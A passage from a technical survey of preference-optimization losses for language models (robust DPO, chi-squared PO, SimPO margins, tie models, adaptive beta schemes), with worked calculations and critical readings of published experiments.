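robust loss = [(1 − epsilon) × loss for the recorded label − epsilon × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2 × epsilon).

Averaged over random label flips, the robust DPO loss equals the DPO loss on the clean labels, but this only helps when several labels inform the same parameters. On a single label, the gradient weight never drops below epsilon/(1 − 2 × epsilon), where epsilon is the flip rate. For epsilon = 0.1, that minimum is 0.125. The gap between the chosen and rejected rewards then keeps growing at a steady rate and the loss has no lower bound, which makes the separable-data problem worse than in plain DPO.

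The table compares the best value of beta × Delta under each loss, with epsilon = 0.1 where it applies.

| Loss | 80% of many labels favour A | One label, for A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.39 | infinite |
| IPO | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Conservative DPO | 1.05 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 1.95 | infinite |

Conservative and robust DPO both use epsilon, the assumed rate of flipped labels, but they correct for it in opposite directions. The conservative loss shrinks the reward gap between the two responses to allow for mistakes, while the robust loss widens it. If a tenth of labels are flipped, the robust loss treats an observed preference rate of 80% as a true rate of 87.5%.

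In a test on film reviews, Chowdhury and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels and trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 with robust DPO, 0.88 with plain DPO, 0.83 with conservative DPO and 0.82 with IPO. Plain DPO trained on clean labels also scored 0.99. The batch size was 16, so the run made only 1.6 passes over the data, and what the model learned across many pairs could still outweigh what it memorised from individual ones. The labels were also flipped in exactly the way the robust loss assumes.

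The dialogue test used a public dataset of human choices with epsilon set to 0.1. Robust DPO improved a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's win rate over the starting model by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for plain DPO and 39.2% for conservative DPO. The methods ranked in the same order as in the film-review test, but the figures have no error ranges. A finite optimum therefore doesn't guarantee a better model after short training.

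Distributionally robust methods minimise the worst loss over datasets close to the observed one, so they don't require a specified flip rate. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that this worst case can include irrelevant data and make the updates too cautious.

### Flip rate or noise scale

A constant flip rate applies even to the easiest pair, like Christiano and colleagues' allowance for random answers. With a noise scale, the error rate shrinks towards zero as the gap grows.

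One label per pair isn't enough to tell the noise scale from a flip rate, and neither are repeated labels on a single pair. If annotators split 90–10, the pair could have a gap of d/s = 2.2 and no flips, or a very large gap and a 10% flip rate. Repeated labels on several pairs can help, especially if some pairs have an obvious answer, such as a correct sum next to a wrong one. A flip rate explains the data better if agreement on those pairs levels off at 90% however obvious the error becomes, and the noise scale explains it better if agreement approaches 100%.

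Three answers to the same prompt provide another test. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 80% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. Without flips, Bradley-Terry multiplies the two odds, 4 × 4 = 16, and predicts that 94% prefer A to C. With a 10% flip rate, each observed 80% implies clean odds of 7 to 1. The clean odds of A over C are then 49 to 1, and flips lower the observed rate to 88%. About 300 labels per pair would usually be enough to tell 94% from 88%. Other departures from Bradley-Terry, such as Xing's attention effects, could lower the rate by a similar amount, so the obvious pairs are the better test.

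Asking the same person twice also helps separate random slips from real differences in taste, because slips should often disappear the second time while differences in taste should remain. When the dataset has only one label per pair, neither epsilon nor s distinguishes the two.

### Answers the data barely cover

Repeated labels wouldn't help with answers that never appear in the dataset. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak for such answers. They assume that annotators compare answers sampled from the reference policy. If that policy rarely produces an answer, the answer rarely gets a label, and its estimated reward is little more than a guess. A good penalty should strongly discourage the trained policy from relying on that guess.

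The chi-squared divergence here is half the average of (trained/reference − 1)² over answers from the reference policy. Suppose training raises an answer's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and scales the others down evenly. The KL divergence is only 0.83, but the chi-squared divergence is about 500. If rewards span a range of 1 and the penalty coefficient is 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty can multiply a rare answer's probability by up to about 22,000. Under a chi-squared penalty, the limit is roughly 11.

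The resulting method, chi-squared preference optimization, changes one part of the DPO loss. It replaces the log of the ratio between trained and reference probabilities with the ratio plus its log. The log term keeps some KL penalty, which the derivation needs.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the argument with four answers. In a version with 100 comparisons, the reference policy gives a safe answer with reward 0.5 half the time. It gives two rare answers 0.5% of the time each, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0, and a useless answer with reward 0 the rest of the time. There is a 13% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. The labels then can't show which one is good, so the reward model may pick the wrong one. If it does, the optimal policies are as follows.

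| Penalty | Safe answer | Wrong rare answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, coefficient 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| KL, coefficient 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| Chi-squared plus KL, coefficient 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the model does worse than the reference policy, which averages about 0.26. A coefficient of 0.2 gives close to the best result possible with a KL penalty here, but that result is still worse than the mixed penalty's. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO's disadvantage in examples like this persists as the dataset grows, even with the best beta.

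They also prove a general guarantee: with enough data, the new method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the reference policy covers well. The proof assumes that Bradley-Terry holds, that the language model can represent the regularised optimum, and that implied reward gaps are bounded. If preferences can form cycles, no algorithm has this guarantee. The error bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the range of the rewards. This factor is about 22,000 for R = 5, so the bound is not very informative for datasets of ordinary size.

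The theory does give beta a clearer meaning. When the developer doesn't know how well the data cover good answers, the recommended beta is proportional to 1/sqrt(n), where n is the number of labels, so four times as many labels would halve it. Beta then behaves like a prior, which has less influence as data accumulate, rather than like a fixed KL coefficient.

When each pair is labelled only once, chi-squared preference optimization needs clipping to have a finite stopping point. Without it, the model could keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability toward zero. The algorithm clips the implied reward gap at 2R, where R is the reward range the developer assumes, so that assumption sets the scale.

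Huang and colleagues tested the method by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. The table shows win rates against a baseline, judged by GPT-4o and averaged over three seeds.

| beta | Epochs | Chi-squared | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
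| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

DPO gets worse with every extra pass over the data, as the single-label argument would suggest. The chi-squared version is much less sensitive to a small beta or long training. But at the standard setting of beta = 0.05 and one epoch, the difference is within the error range, so the experiment shows that the chi-squared version tolerates bad settings better, not that its best model is better. The same beta also imposes a stronger penalty in the chi-squared version, which kept its models closer to the reference policy. Showing that the shape of the penalty matters as well as its strength would require comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence.

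## Fixed target margins in losses without a reference model

The SimPO loss drops the reference policy and uses one target margin, gamma, for every pair. In a shorter notation, it is

SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × g − gamma).

Here g is the per-token gap, the chosen answer's average log-probability per token minus the rejected answer's. The formula has no term for the model that training started from, so neither beta nor gamma can mean what beta means in DPO.

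### Averages and the threshold gamma/beta

Every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability. If each token has a log-probability of −1, a 100-token answer totals −100 and a 200-token answer totals −200. In a loss based on totals, the shorter answer would score 100 higher. When annotators chose the longer one, training would have to raise its log-probability by 100 just to make the scores equal. Dividing each total by the number of tokens gives both answers a score of −1.

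In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen tested what each part of the loss contributes. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Mistral 7B, base | Mistral 7B, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% |
| Gamma set to 0 | 16.8% | 30.9% |
| No division by length | 11.9% | 19.1% |

Without the division, the models wrote long, repetitive text. The margin mattered much less, especially for the instruction-tuned model.

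Taking beta outside the bracket shows what gamma does:

SimPO loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (g − gamma/beta)).

The threshold on the per-token gap is gamma/beta, measured in nats (natural-log units). With beta = 2 and gamma = 1, it is half a nat per token, so the chosen answer's typical token must be 1.65 times as probable as the rejected answer's for the loss to fall to 0.69. For two 200-token answers, that adds up to 100 nats, which makes the chosen answer about 10^43 times as probable as the rejected one. Doubling beta halves the threshold even if gamma and the annotators stay the same, so gamma doesn't measure strength of preference. Meng and colleagues recommend a beta of 2.0 to 2.5 and a gamma of 0.5 to 1.5, which puts the threshold between 0.2 and 0.75 nats.

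The chosen answer's average log-probability must be at least gamma / beta higher than the rejected answer's. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) leaves out beta and gives the threshold as gamma, which is true only when beta = 1. With beta = 10 and gamma = 0.5, the threshold is 0.05 nats, a tenth of gamma.

SimPO's upward push on the gap is still at half its maximum when the gap reaches the target, gamma/beta, and it fades gradually beyond that point. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) gives the ratio correctly but describes the push as ending there. Unlike IPO's loss, SimPO's never pushes the gap back down once it passes the target.

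### Beta as an entropy weight

With no reference policy in the loss, beta can't be a KL coefficient. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, find a different origin for beta. They start from an objective that maximises average reward plus a weight times the entropy of the model's answers. Its solution gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r/weight). Solving for r and substituting into Bradley-Terry, as in the DPO derivation, gives

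P(annotator picks the chosen answer) = sigmoid(weight × [log-probability of chosen − log-probability of rejected]).

Beta is then the entropy weight, or that weight divided by s if the derivation keeps the noise scale. Like the plain entropy bonus that Xiao and colleagues tried, this objective in effect uses a uniform reference policy, so it doesn't favour fluent text.

Çağatan and Akgün say that SimPO's length division and gamma don't follow from this derivation and are practical additions. With the length division, the weight on an answer's total log-probability is beta divided by the answer's length. If beta is 2, that weight is 0.02 for a 100-token answer and 0.005 for a 400-token one, so no single entropy weight describes the loss. The division also explains why SimPO's betas look so large next to DPO's. For two 200-token answers, a SimPO beta of 2 multiplies the difference in total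 log-probability by 0.01, which is at the bottom of the usual DPO range.

Meng and colleagues found that raising beta kept SimPO models closer to their starting point, although the effect was stronger for DPO at high values. With a larger beta, the loss flattens at a smaller gap, so training pushes the model less far. A fall in KL divergence as beta rises therefore doesn't show that beta is a KL coefficient, because the same thing happens with SimPO, whose loss isn't derived from an objective with a KL term. Meng and colleagues attribute SimPO's fairly low divergence to small learning rates, varied data and the tendency of language models to keep what they already know.

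### What happens as gamma grows

Meng and colleagues (2024) also trained the Mistral base model with a range of gammas. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose with gamma, but the AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. Larger margins spread out the reward gaps and lowered the average log-probability of the chosen answers. A developer who tuned gamma by accuracy would therefore pick a value too large for the best win rate.

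Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, examine why beta and gamma are hard to tune together. They start with how beta distributes the gradient across pairs. When gamma is 0, the upward push on the per-token gap g has the same form as in DPO, beta × sigmoid(−beta × g).

| Per-token gap g | beta = 2 | beta = 5 | beta = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (wrong order) | 1.46 | 4.62 | 9.93 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
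| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.0005 |

AdamW cancels most of the overall gradient scale, so the relative weights of pairs at a given beta matter more than their absolute sizes. At beta = 2, a pair in the wrong order by 0.5 gets 2.7 times the gradient weight of a pair in the right order by 0.5. At beta = 10, it gets 148 times the weight. Beta therefore determines which well-separated pairs still influence training.

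Gamma changes how large a pair's gap must be before the pair stops contributing much to the gradient, though Fan and colleagues treat it as a constant shift and leave it out of this part of the analysis. At beta = 10 and gamma = 6, a pair with a gap of 0.5 is still below the threshold of 0.6, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 7.3, compared with 0.07 when gamma is 0.

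They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on low-gap data, where the two answers were close in quality, and on high-gap data, where they were far apart. GPT-4 judged the results. The thresholds in brackets follow from their settings.

| Data | beta | gamma = 6 | gamma = 3 | gamma = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 2 | 3.2% (3.0 nats) | 46.9% (1.5 nats) | 49.5% (0.5 nats) |
| High-gap | 10 | 31.5% (0.6 nats) | 30.7% (0.3 nats) | 30.2% (0.1 nats) |

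Fan and colleagues conclude that gamma's effect depends on the data. They may be right, but their experiment can't show this because beta changed along with the data. The low-gap runs covered thresholds from 0.5 to 3 nats, while no high-gap run went above 0.6. A threshold of 3 nats means the chosen answer's typical token must be about 20 times as probable as the rejected answer's, which might ruin a model trained on either kind of data. Running both datasets at the same beta and thresholds would settle the question.

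Low-gap data may need a smaller gamma because similar answers share many tokens, and shared tokens can't contribute much to the gap. Suppose two 100-token answers are identical for their first 90 tokens. A threshold of half a nat per token requires a total gap of 50 nats, which must all come from the last ten tokens. If the gap is spread evenly, each of those tokens must be about 150 times as probable in the chosen answer as in the rejected one. At the failed setting of gamma = 6 and beta = 2, the factor would be about 10^13 per token.

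A second argument in *ξ-DPO* treats gamma as a substitute for the missing reference policy. Dividing the log-probabilities in DPO by length turns the loss into SimPO's with a separate gamma for each pair, equal to beta times the reference policy's per-token log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected answers. The algebra is right, but SimPO uses the same gamma for every pair. A constant gamma of 1 with beta = 2 would describe a reference policy that favours every chosen answer by half a nat per token. A real reference policy favours the rejected answer for some pairs, which would need a negative gamma. Çağatan and Akgün found that the reference policy's gaps stayed within a narrow range during a DPO run, which they consider consistent with a fixed margin. However, they plotted batch averages, which hide most of the variation between pairs.

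### Margins set from the model's own gaps

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) varies the margin by pair, using the model's current reward gap instead of a human rating. The method, γ-PO, keeps the average margin at a chosen value and adjusts the margins across pairs to reduce the loss, with a penalty for moving too far from equal margins. Cutting the margin lowers the loss most on pairs that the model orders wrongly or barely separates, so those pairs end up with small margins, while pairs with wide gaps get larger ones.

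The table gives the settings Sun and colleagues used and the average of three win rates, the two from AlpacaEval 2 and the one from Arena-Hard.

| Model | beta | Average gamma | gamma/beta | SimPO | SimPO with γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 44.1 | 47.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.5 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 26.9 | 29.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 63.6 | 66.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 40.2 | 46.0 |

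The thresholds (gamma/beta) are all far below 0.2 nats, the bottom of Meng and colleagues' recommended range. The best gamma varied more than threefold across the four models, and a change of annotator can't explain this because the same reward model labelled the pairs for all of them. The threshold varied only twofold, which suggests that developers should compare gamma/beta across projects rather than gamma.

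For Llama and Gemma, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score rose by only 1.1 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5 on the raw win rate. Their Arena-Hard scores rose more, by 5.8 points for Llama and 6.7 for Gemma.

Sun and colleagues explain the gains by saying that small gaps signal doubtful labels. If so, γ-PO should help more when more labels are wrong. But when they flipped 10% and 20% of the labels for Mistral, the average gain over SimPO fell from 2.1 points on the original labels to 1.4 and 1.6 points. A small gap can also mean that the label is right and the model hasn't learned it yet.

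The γ-PO paper's theoretical link to label smoothing also has a problem. The paper equates the γ-PO loss with one that assumes a fraction epsilon of labels are flipped, then solves for epsilon. But whenever the method lowers the margin on a correctly ordered pair, the formula gives a negative epsilon, which can't be a flip rate.

Fan and colleagues go further and remove beta. They replace the per-token gap with a ratio,

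(average for chosen − average for rejected) / |average for chosen + average for rejected|,

in which beta cancels. The loss is the squared distance between this ratio and a target, ξ. They set ξ at a high percentile of the ratios under the starting model, the 95th for low-gap data and the 99.9th for high-gap data. On one dataset this gave ξ = 0.35, which means that the rejected answer's average log-probability is about twice as far below zero as the chosen answer's. The resulting models beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 in four setups.

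The loss has little effect on pairs that have passed the target. When Fan and colleagues changed it to pull such pairs back, the win rate on one Llama model dropped from 57.5% to 21.7%, below the 24.0% it had before preference training. The target therefore works here as a minimum gap rather than the correct size of the gap. It is computed entirely from the starting model's probabilities on the dataset, so it can't measure how strongly any annotator preferred one response to the other.

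### Overoptimization without a reference policy

Meng and colleagues saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, but they warn that a model trained with SimPO could reach a low loss while its answers get worse. Çağatan and Akgün produced such a failure when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10^−6, which works for DPO on this task, SimPO overoptimised at every gamma they tried: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2. The probabilities of the answers fell sharply, and larger margins made the problem worse.

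At a fifth of that learning rate, SimPO did much better with gammas from 0 to 1, so the failure isn't a fixed property of the loss. With no reference policy to limit how far the model changed, the learning rate had to limit it, and no choice of gamma could do so instead. One run per setting is weak evidence for ranking the margins, but it is enough to show the failure, which appeared at all five.

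Çağatan and Akgün also tested whether the entropy weight restrains a model. They ran online reinforcement learning with a learned reward model, replacing the KL penalty with a length-normalised entropy bonus. At a learning rate of 10^−6, the models overoptimised regardless of the entropy weight. The 1-billion-parameter model trained stably at 10^−7, but did about as well with the weight set to zero. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did not improve on its starting point even at 5 × 10^−8, while the version with a KL penalty stayed stable at 10^−6.

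A KL penalty pulls a drifting model back, but an entropy bonus can reward the drift because it grows when the model gives its own answers lower probability. These runs were online, so the model kept generating new answers, whereas SimPO trains on a fixed dataset, which limits what the model can exploit. Even so, the results are a good reason not to expect beta to protect against drift as a KL coefficient does.

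### Why gamma is neither a home advantage nor a tie threshold

Meng and colleagues justify gamma mainly by analogy with classifiers, where a wider margin between two classes often improves accuracy on new data. Sweeps over gamma can test this claim about training. In a footnote they add that this margin is known as a "home advantage" in Bradley-Terry models, which would make gamma a statistical quantity that could be estimated from data.

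A real home advantage depends on something known before the result. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025) describes the standard version for chess, which adds a constant to the log-odds for whoever plays white. In preference data, the equivalent would be a bonus for the answer shown first. If first-shown answers won 60% of comparisons between equally good answers, the bonus would be 0.41. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) shows how to fit such an effect by choosing the value at which the expected number of home wins equals the observed number.

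SimPO's loss always subtracts gamma from the lead of the answer labelled as the winner. Lowering gamma therefore always reduces the loss, and fitting it to the data would send it to minus infinity. A developer can choose gamma but can't estimate it from the preference labels. Sun and colleagues ran into this problem when they made the margin adjustable, and their penalty is partly meant to prevent it.

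The tie reading looks more promising, because SimPO's loss has the same form as the win term in one of the tie models that Chen and colleagues used. That model comes from Rao and Kupper (1967), who reasoned that judges can't perceive very small differences and declare a tie when the perceived difference falls below a threshold. With gamma = 1, two equally good answers each have a 27% chance of winning, and the remaining 46% could be ties.

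A tie threshold has to be estimated from ties, and SimPO's data contain none. In the instruction-tuned experiments, Meng and colleagues generated five answers per prompt and kept the ones that a reward model scored highest and lowest. If the Rao-Kupper model is fitted to data without ties, the best threshold is zero. Butler and Whelan's fitting rule leads to the same conclusion for Davidson's tie model, because it matches the expected number of ties to the observed number.

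Perhaps ties occurred and someone discarded them. The loss should then use the probability that A wins given that the comparison wasn't a tie. In Davidson's model, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry probability, with no margin at all. In the Rao-Kupper model, the odds of A over B become

sigmoid(d − gamma) / sigmoid(−d − gamma).

Suppose A wins 75% of the comparisons that remain after close calls are discarded, and gamma = 1. Setting these odds to 3 gives a reward gap of 0.76, compared with 1.10 under plain Bradley-Terry. The correct adjustment shrinks the gap because discarding close calls makes A's recorded majority overstate it. SimPO's margin instead raises the fitted gap to 1.78, as a rating margin of 1 would.

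Even with recorded ties, one constant threshold might not fit every pair. In 19,453 master-level chess games, Glickman found that draws became more common as the players' average rating rose, after controlling for the difference in their ratings. If annotators likewise declare ties more often between two excellent answers than between two poor ones, the threshold would have to change with the quality of the pair.

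## Letting the scale vary by annotator, prompt or pair

If a noise scale or a beta measures annotators' confidence, one value for a whole dataset is a crude approximation, because people find some comparisons easier than others. Letting the value vary with confidence should then improve training, and the fitted values should match how often people agree. These are separate predictions, since a method can train a better model with values unrelated to annotators.

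### Rationality estimated from people's choices

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal and colleagues studied a robot that has to learn how much a person values each colour of square on a grid. The person gives the robot three kinds of feedback: steering it (a demonstration), picking the better of two routes (a comparison), and halting it at the best point along a route (an emergency stop). Each kind has its own rationality coefficient, 1/s, because steering well may be harder than picking a route.

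They estimated the coefficients with the calibration described earlier, collecting five responses to each of four known reward functions. They then used five more responses to infer an unknown reward. With simulated people who followed the Boltzmann rule, the fitted coefficient worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the default of 1 when the choices were very noisy.

Overestimating the coefficient did more harm than underestimating it. Suppose there are only two possible reward functions. One scores A higher than B by 1, the other scores B higher by 1, and the first is correct. Each choice of A multiplies the odds of the correct function by e^c, where c is the assumed coefficient, and each choice of B divides them by e^c. A person with a true coefficient of 0.5 picks B 38% of the time, so B wins a majority of five comparisons 28% of the time. After a 3–2 split for B, assuming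 c = 0.5 gives the wrong function a probability of 62%, but assuming c = 5 gives it 99.3%. By contrast, if a person with a true coefficient of 5 picks A all five times, assuming c = 0.5 still gives the correct function a probability of 92%.

Ghosal and colleagues prove that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient grows. They also claim that if the person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any coefficient. This isn't true in general, because a reward function that favors the same options by a wider gap makes the same choices more probable. Their advice to underestimate the coefficient rather than overestimate it doesn't depend on that claim.

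The advice doesn't carry over directly to language models, though. The robot chooses among about 1,000 candidate reward functions of fixed size, whereas training can rescale an ordinary reward model's scores to compensate for any shared coefficient. For such a model, only differences in the coefficient between annotators, prompts or pairs can change the relative sizes of the rewards.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting the coefficient helped when people were short-sighted or fixated on the most intense moment, but not when they overestimated the chance of good outcomes. In one extreme case of short-sightedness, the fitted coefficient was nearly the same for every reward function. The Boltzmann model could match the person's behaviour almost perfectly, but the inferred rewards were still worse than those from the correct model of the bias, because many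 reward functions explained the behaviour equally well. A coefficient can therefore be stable and fit well without measuring random error.

The test with real people had seven participants. Steering was difficult because the robot slipped, while comparing routes was easy. Fitting a coefficient on four reward functions improved the robot's inferences about a fifth function from demonstrations, but made little difference for comparisons, where people made few mistakes. The benefit was especially large when the robot could choose which kind of feedback to request. The test was small, but it supports the confidence reading, since a value estimated from some of a person's choices helped to interpret others.

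### Lower rationality where bias is likely

To train a reward model, Horter and colleagues calculate each comparison's coefficient from D, their language model's estimate of the probability that the annotator's choice reflects a cognitive bias:

rationality coefficient = sigmoid(k × (theta − D)),

where theta is a threshold and k sets how sharply the coefficient falls around it. With theta = 0.5 and k = 10, a choice that looks biased (D = 0.9) gets a coefficient of 0.018, and one that looks sound (D = 0.1) gets 0.982.

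Horter and colleagues created the preferences without human annotators. They took questions designed to trigger cognitive biases, paired a correct answer with a biased one, and by default marked the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. At the start of training, the push from each pair is half its coefficient. If the detector is right about every pair, the biased labels push with an average strength of 0.75 × 0.018/2 = 0.007, and the correct ones with 0.25 × 0.982/2 = 0.123. The correct labels have the larger effect, despite being the minority, because another model has identified the labels to ignore. Horter and colleagues report that the trained models preferred biased answers less often and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

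This coefficient isn't a noise scale in the Bradley-Terry sense, because it depends on which answer the annotator chose. Suppose the correct answer leads by 2. With the coefficients above, the probability of choosing it is sigmoid(0.982 × 2), or 88%, and the probability of choosing the biased answer is sigmoid(−0.018 × 2), or 49%. These add up to 137% rather than 100%. A bias also pushes people in a particular direction, like the defaults in Xing's model, whereas a low coefficient describes choices that are closer to random. The experiments show that a model can filter out suspect labels, but they don't test whether the coefficient reflects how consistent an annotator is.

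### Beta by batch

*β-DPO* sets a new beta for each batch of training pairs:

beta = beta0 × [1 + alpha × (batch average of beta0 × Delta − running average)].

The signal comes from the policy itself. If the model already separates the pairs in a batch widely, beta goes up. The motivation was the experiment with similar and easily distinguished answers, for which Fan and colleagues give these win rates (the original text puts the first at 42%):

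| Data | beta = 0.1 | beta = 0.3 | beta = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-gap | 43% | 37% | 33% |
| High-gap | 7% | 28% | 31% |

No annotator compared the answers in the high-gap pairs. The researchers added the rejected answers later and assumed they were worse, so a high gap doesn't show that annotators were confident. Fan and colleagues attribute the pattern to a larger beta shifting the gradient towards pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, which helps when many pairs are easy.

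*β-DPO* found that setting a separate beta for each pair worked worse than setting one for the whole batch, though it should work at least as well if beta measured confidence in a label. When 40% of the pairs were high-gap, the win rate was 29% for plain DPO, 35% with beta set by batch and 17% with beta set by pair. The per-pair version still did poorly when it used an external reward model's scores instead of the policy's gaps. In one SimPO experiment, it lowered the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 53.7% to 49.1%, while the batch version raised it to 54.9%.

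The average gap across 64 randomly drawn pairs varies only about an eighth as much as the individual gaps, so a batch-level beta carries little information about any one pair. Part of the method's gain comes from leaving out 20% of each batch, mostly pairs with unusual gaps. For a 2.8-billion-parameter model, this filter alone raised the win rate from 51.5% to 53.4%. Changing beta alone raised it to 55.2%, and the two together raised it to 57.1%.

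*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) reports that the method had a win rate of only 8.6% against plain DPO for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. However, the paper's version of the method uses Delta where the original formula has beta0 × Delta. At the paper's settings of beta0 = 0.05 and alpha = 0.2, this version cuts beta to the minimum of 0.001 for a batch whose average Delta is 5 below the running average. The original formula would cut it by 5%. The low win rate is therefore weak evidence about how well the original method works.

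### Beta by pair

SP²DPO, the method of He and colleagues, takes its signal from other models before training begins. Three language models rate how large the difference between two answers is and how confident they are that the label is right, both from 0 to 1. Each model does this under three differently worded prompts. The method takes the median across prompts, averages across models, and sets

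beta = 0.03 + 0.27 × (magnitude × confidence).

Multiplying the size of a difference by its certainty combines two quantities that the noise scale is supposed to separate. A small but certain difference (0.2 × 1) and a large but doubtful one (1 × 0.2) both get a beta of 0.084.

Both methods raise beta for clearer differences, but *β-DPO* does so to make updates more cautious, and He and colleagues do so to enforce the label more strongly. A larger beta can do both, since its push starts stronger and fades sooner. The push on a pair with a beta of 0.3 is 10 times that on a pair with a beta of 0.03 at the start, but only 0.07 times as strong when both reach a Delta of 20. He and colleagues use this changing ratio to prove that fixed weights on the pairs can't reproduce the effect of separate betas. AdamW doesn't remove that effect, since it cancels only a factor that all pairs share.

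The table shows length-adjusted scores on AlpacaEval 2.

| | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random beta for each pair | 6.02 | 39.35 | 32.02 |
| Beta from all three judges | 6.82 | 41.02 | 34.19 |
| One beta, best of three values | 7.45 | 41.08 | 34.80 |

The judges' values beat random ones but not a single well-chosen beta. The random values average 0.165, and if the judges' values have a different average, that difference could explain part of their advantage. Shuffling the judges' betas among the pairs would be a better control. He and colleagues also report settings with a single judge that beat the tuned beta on two of four models, by 0.10 and 1.07 points. They chose those settings by their scores on the same benchmark, and they had more options to choose from than the three beta values they tried for plain DPO.

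Geometric averaging adjusts beta with soft labels, which give the probability p that the chosen answer is better. Several people's votes or a model's judgement can supply p. The method replaces each answer's probability in the DPO loss with a weighted geometric mean of both answers' probabilities. For the chosen answer this is

probability(chosen)^p × probability(rejected)^(1 − p),

and for the rejected answer the exponents swap. The same replacement in the reference policy shrinks the log-ratio gap by a factor of 2p − 1, which gives

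loss = −log sigmoid(beta × (2p − 1) × Delta).

A pair with p = 0.75 therefore has half the usual beta, and a pair with p = 0.5 has no effect. But for any p above 0.5, the loss keeps falling as Delta grows. If p were the rate at which annotators choose the answer, Delta should stop growing when beta × Delta reaches log(p/(1 − p)), or 1.1 for p = 0.75. The pair with p = 0.75 also needs twice the Delta of a pair with p = 1 to reach the same loss. Its lower beta makes Delta grow more slowly at first, so its Delta stays smaller only if training stops early enough.

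### Weights for reliability

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, leave beta alone and give each pair a weight w, the probability that its label matches the true preference:

P(recorded label) = w × sigmoid(beta × Delta) + (1 − w) × sigmoid(−beta × Delta).

Setting w = 1 gives plain DPO, w = 0.5 gives the pair no influence, and w = 0 reverses its label. This is the flipped-label model from the discussion of conservative DPO, with a separate flip rate for each pair.

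After an initial DPO run, the method uses the policy to set a weight for each pair. It lowers the weight if the policy ranks the rejected response above the chosen one by a wide enough margin, and a penalty keeps the other weights at exactly 1. The method then trains again with these weights and repeats the process.

Luo and colleagues prove a limit on how reliably anyone can tell whether a single label has been reversed. If the true reward gap d is known (with s = 1) and the label is equally likely to be intact or reversed, the best possible guess is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 10% for a gap of 2.2. Finding every reversed label among n pairs requires gaps of about log n, or 11 for 60,000 pairs. At that gap, a Bradley-Terry annotator would pick the worse answer about once in 60,000 tries.

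In the language-model experiments, 10% to 30% of the labels were reversed. The win rate did not fall as that share grew, and the corrections were concentrated on the reversed labels, so the weights detected artificial errors. But the method also beat plain DPO trained on the clean labels, and undoing the artificial reversals can't explain that. The clean labels may have contained mistakes too, or reducing the influence of pairs that are hard for the model may help in itself. With real annotators, a label that the model confidently contradicts could also be a minority view, and a weight near zero would train the model against that view as if it were a mistake.

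### A noise scale for each prompt

Khorasani and colleagues combine human strength ratings with a scale q that depends on the prompt. They compare two places to put it:

dividing first: −log sigmoid(beta × Delta / q − m)

subtracting first: −log sigmoid((beta × Delta − m) / q).

With a rating margin of m = 2 and beta = 0.05, Delta has to reach 40 for the loss to fall to 0.69 under either form when q = 1. When q = 2, it has to reach 80 if we divide first, but still 40 if we subtract first. Dividing first puts the margin in units of the prompt's noise, so the same rating requires a wider gap on a noisier prompt. Subtracting first keeps the margin in units of reward, and q only changes how sharply the loss responds around the threshold.

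Choices alone can't fix the scale, but margins in known reward units sometimes can. Suppose we knew the value inside the sigmoid for three comparisons of answers to one prompt, with A over B, B over C and A over C, under the subtract-first form. If we add the first two values and subtract the third, the reward gaps cancel and leave

−(m(AB) + m(BC) − m(AC)) / q.

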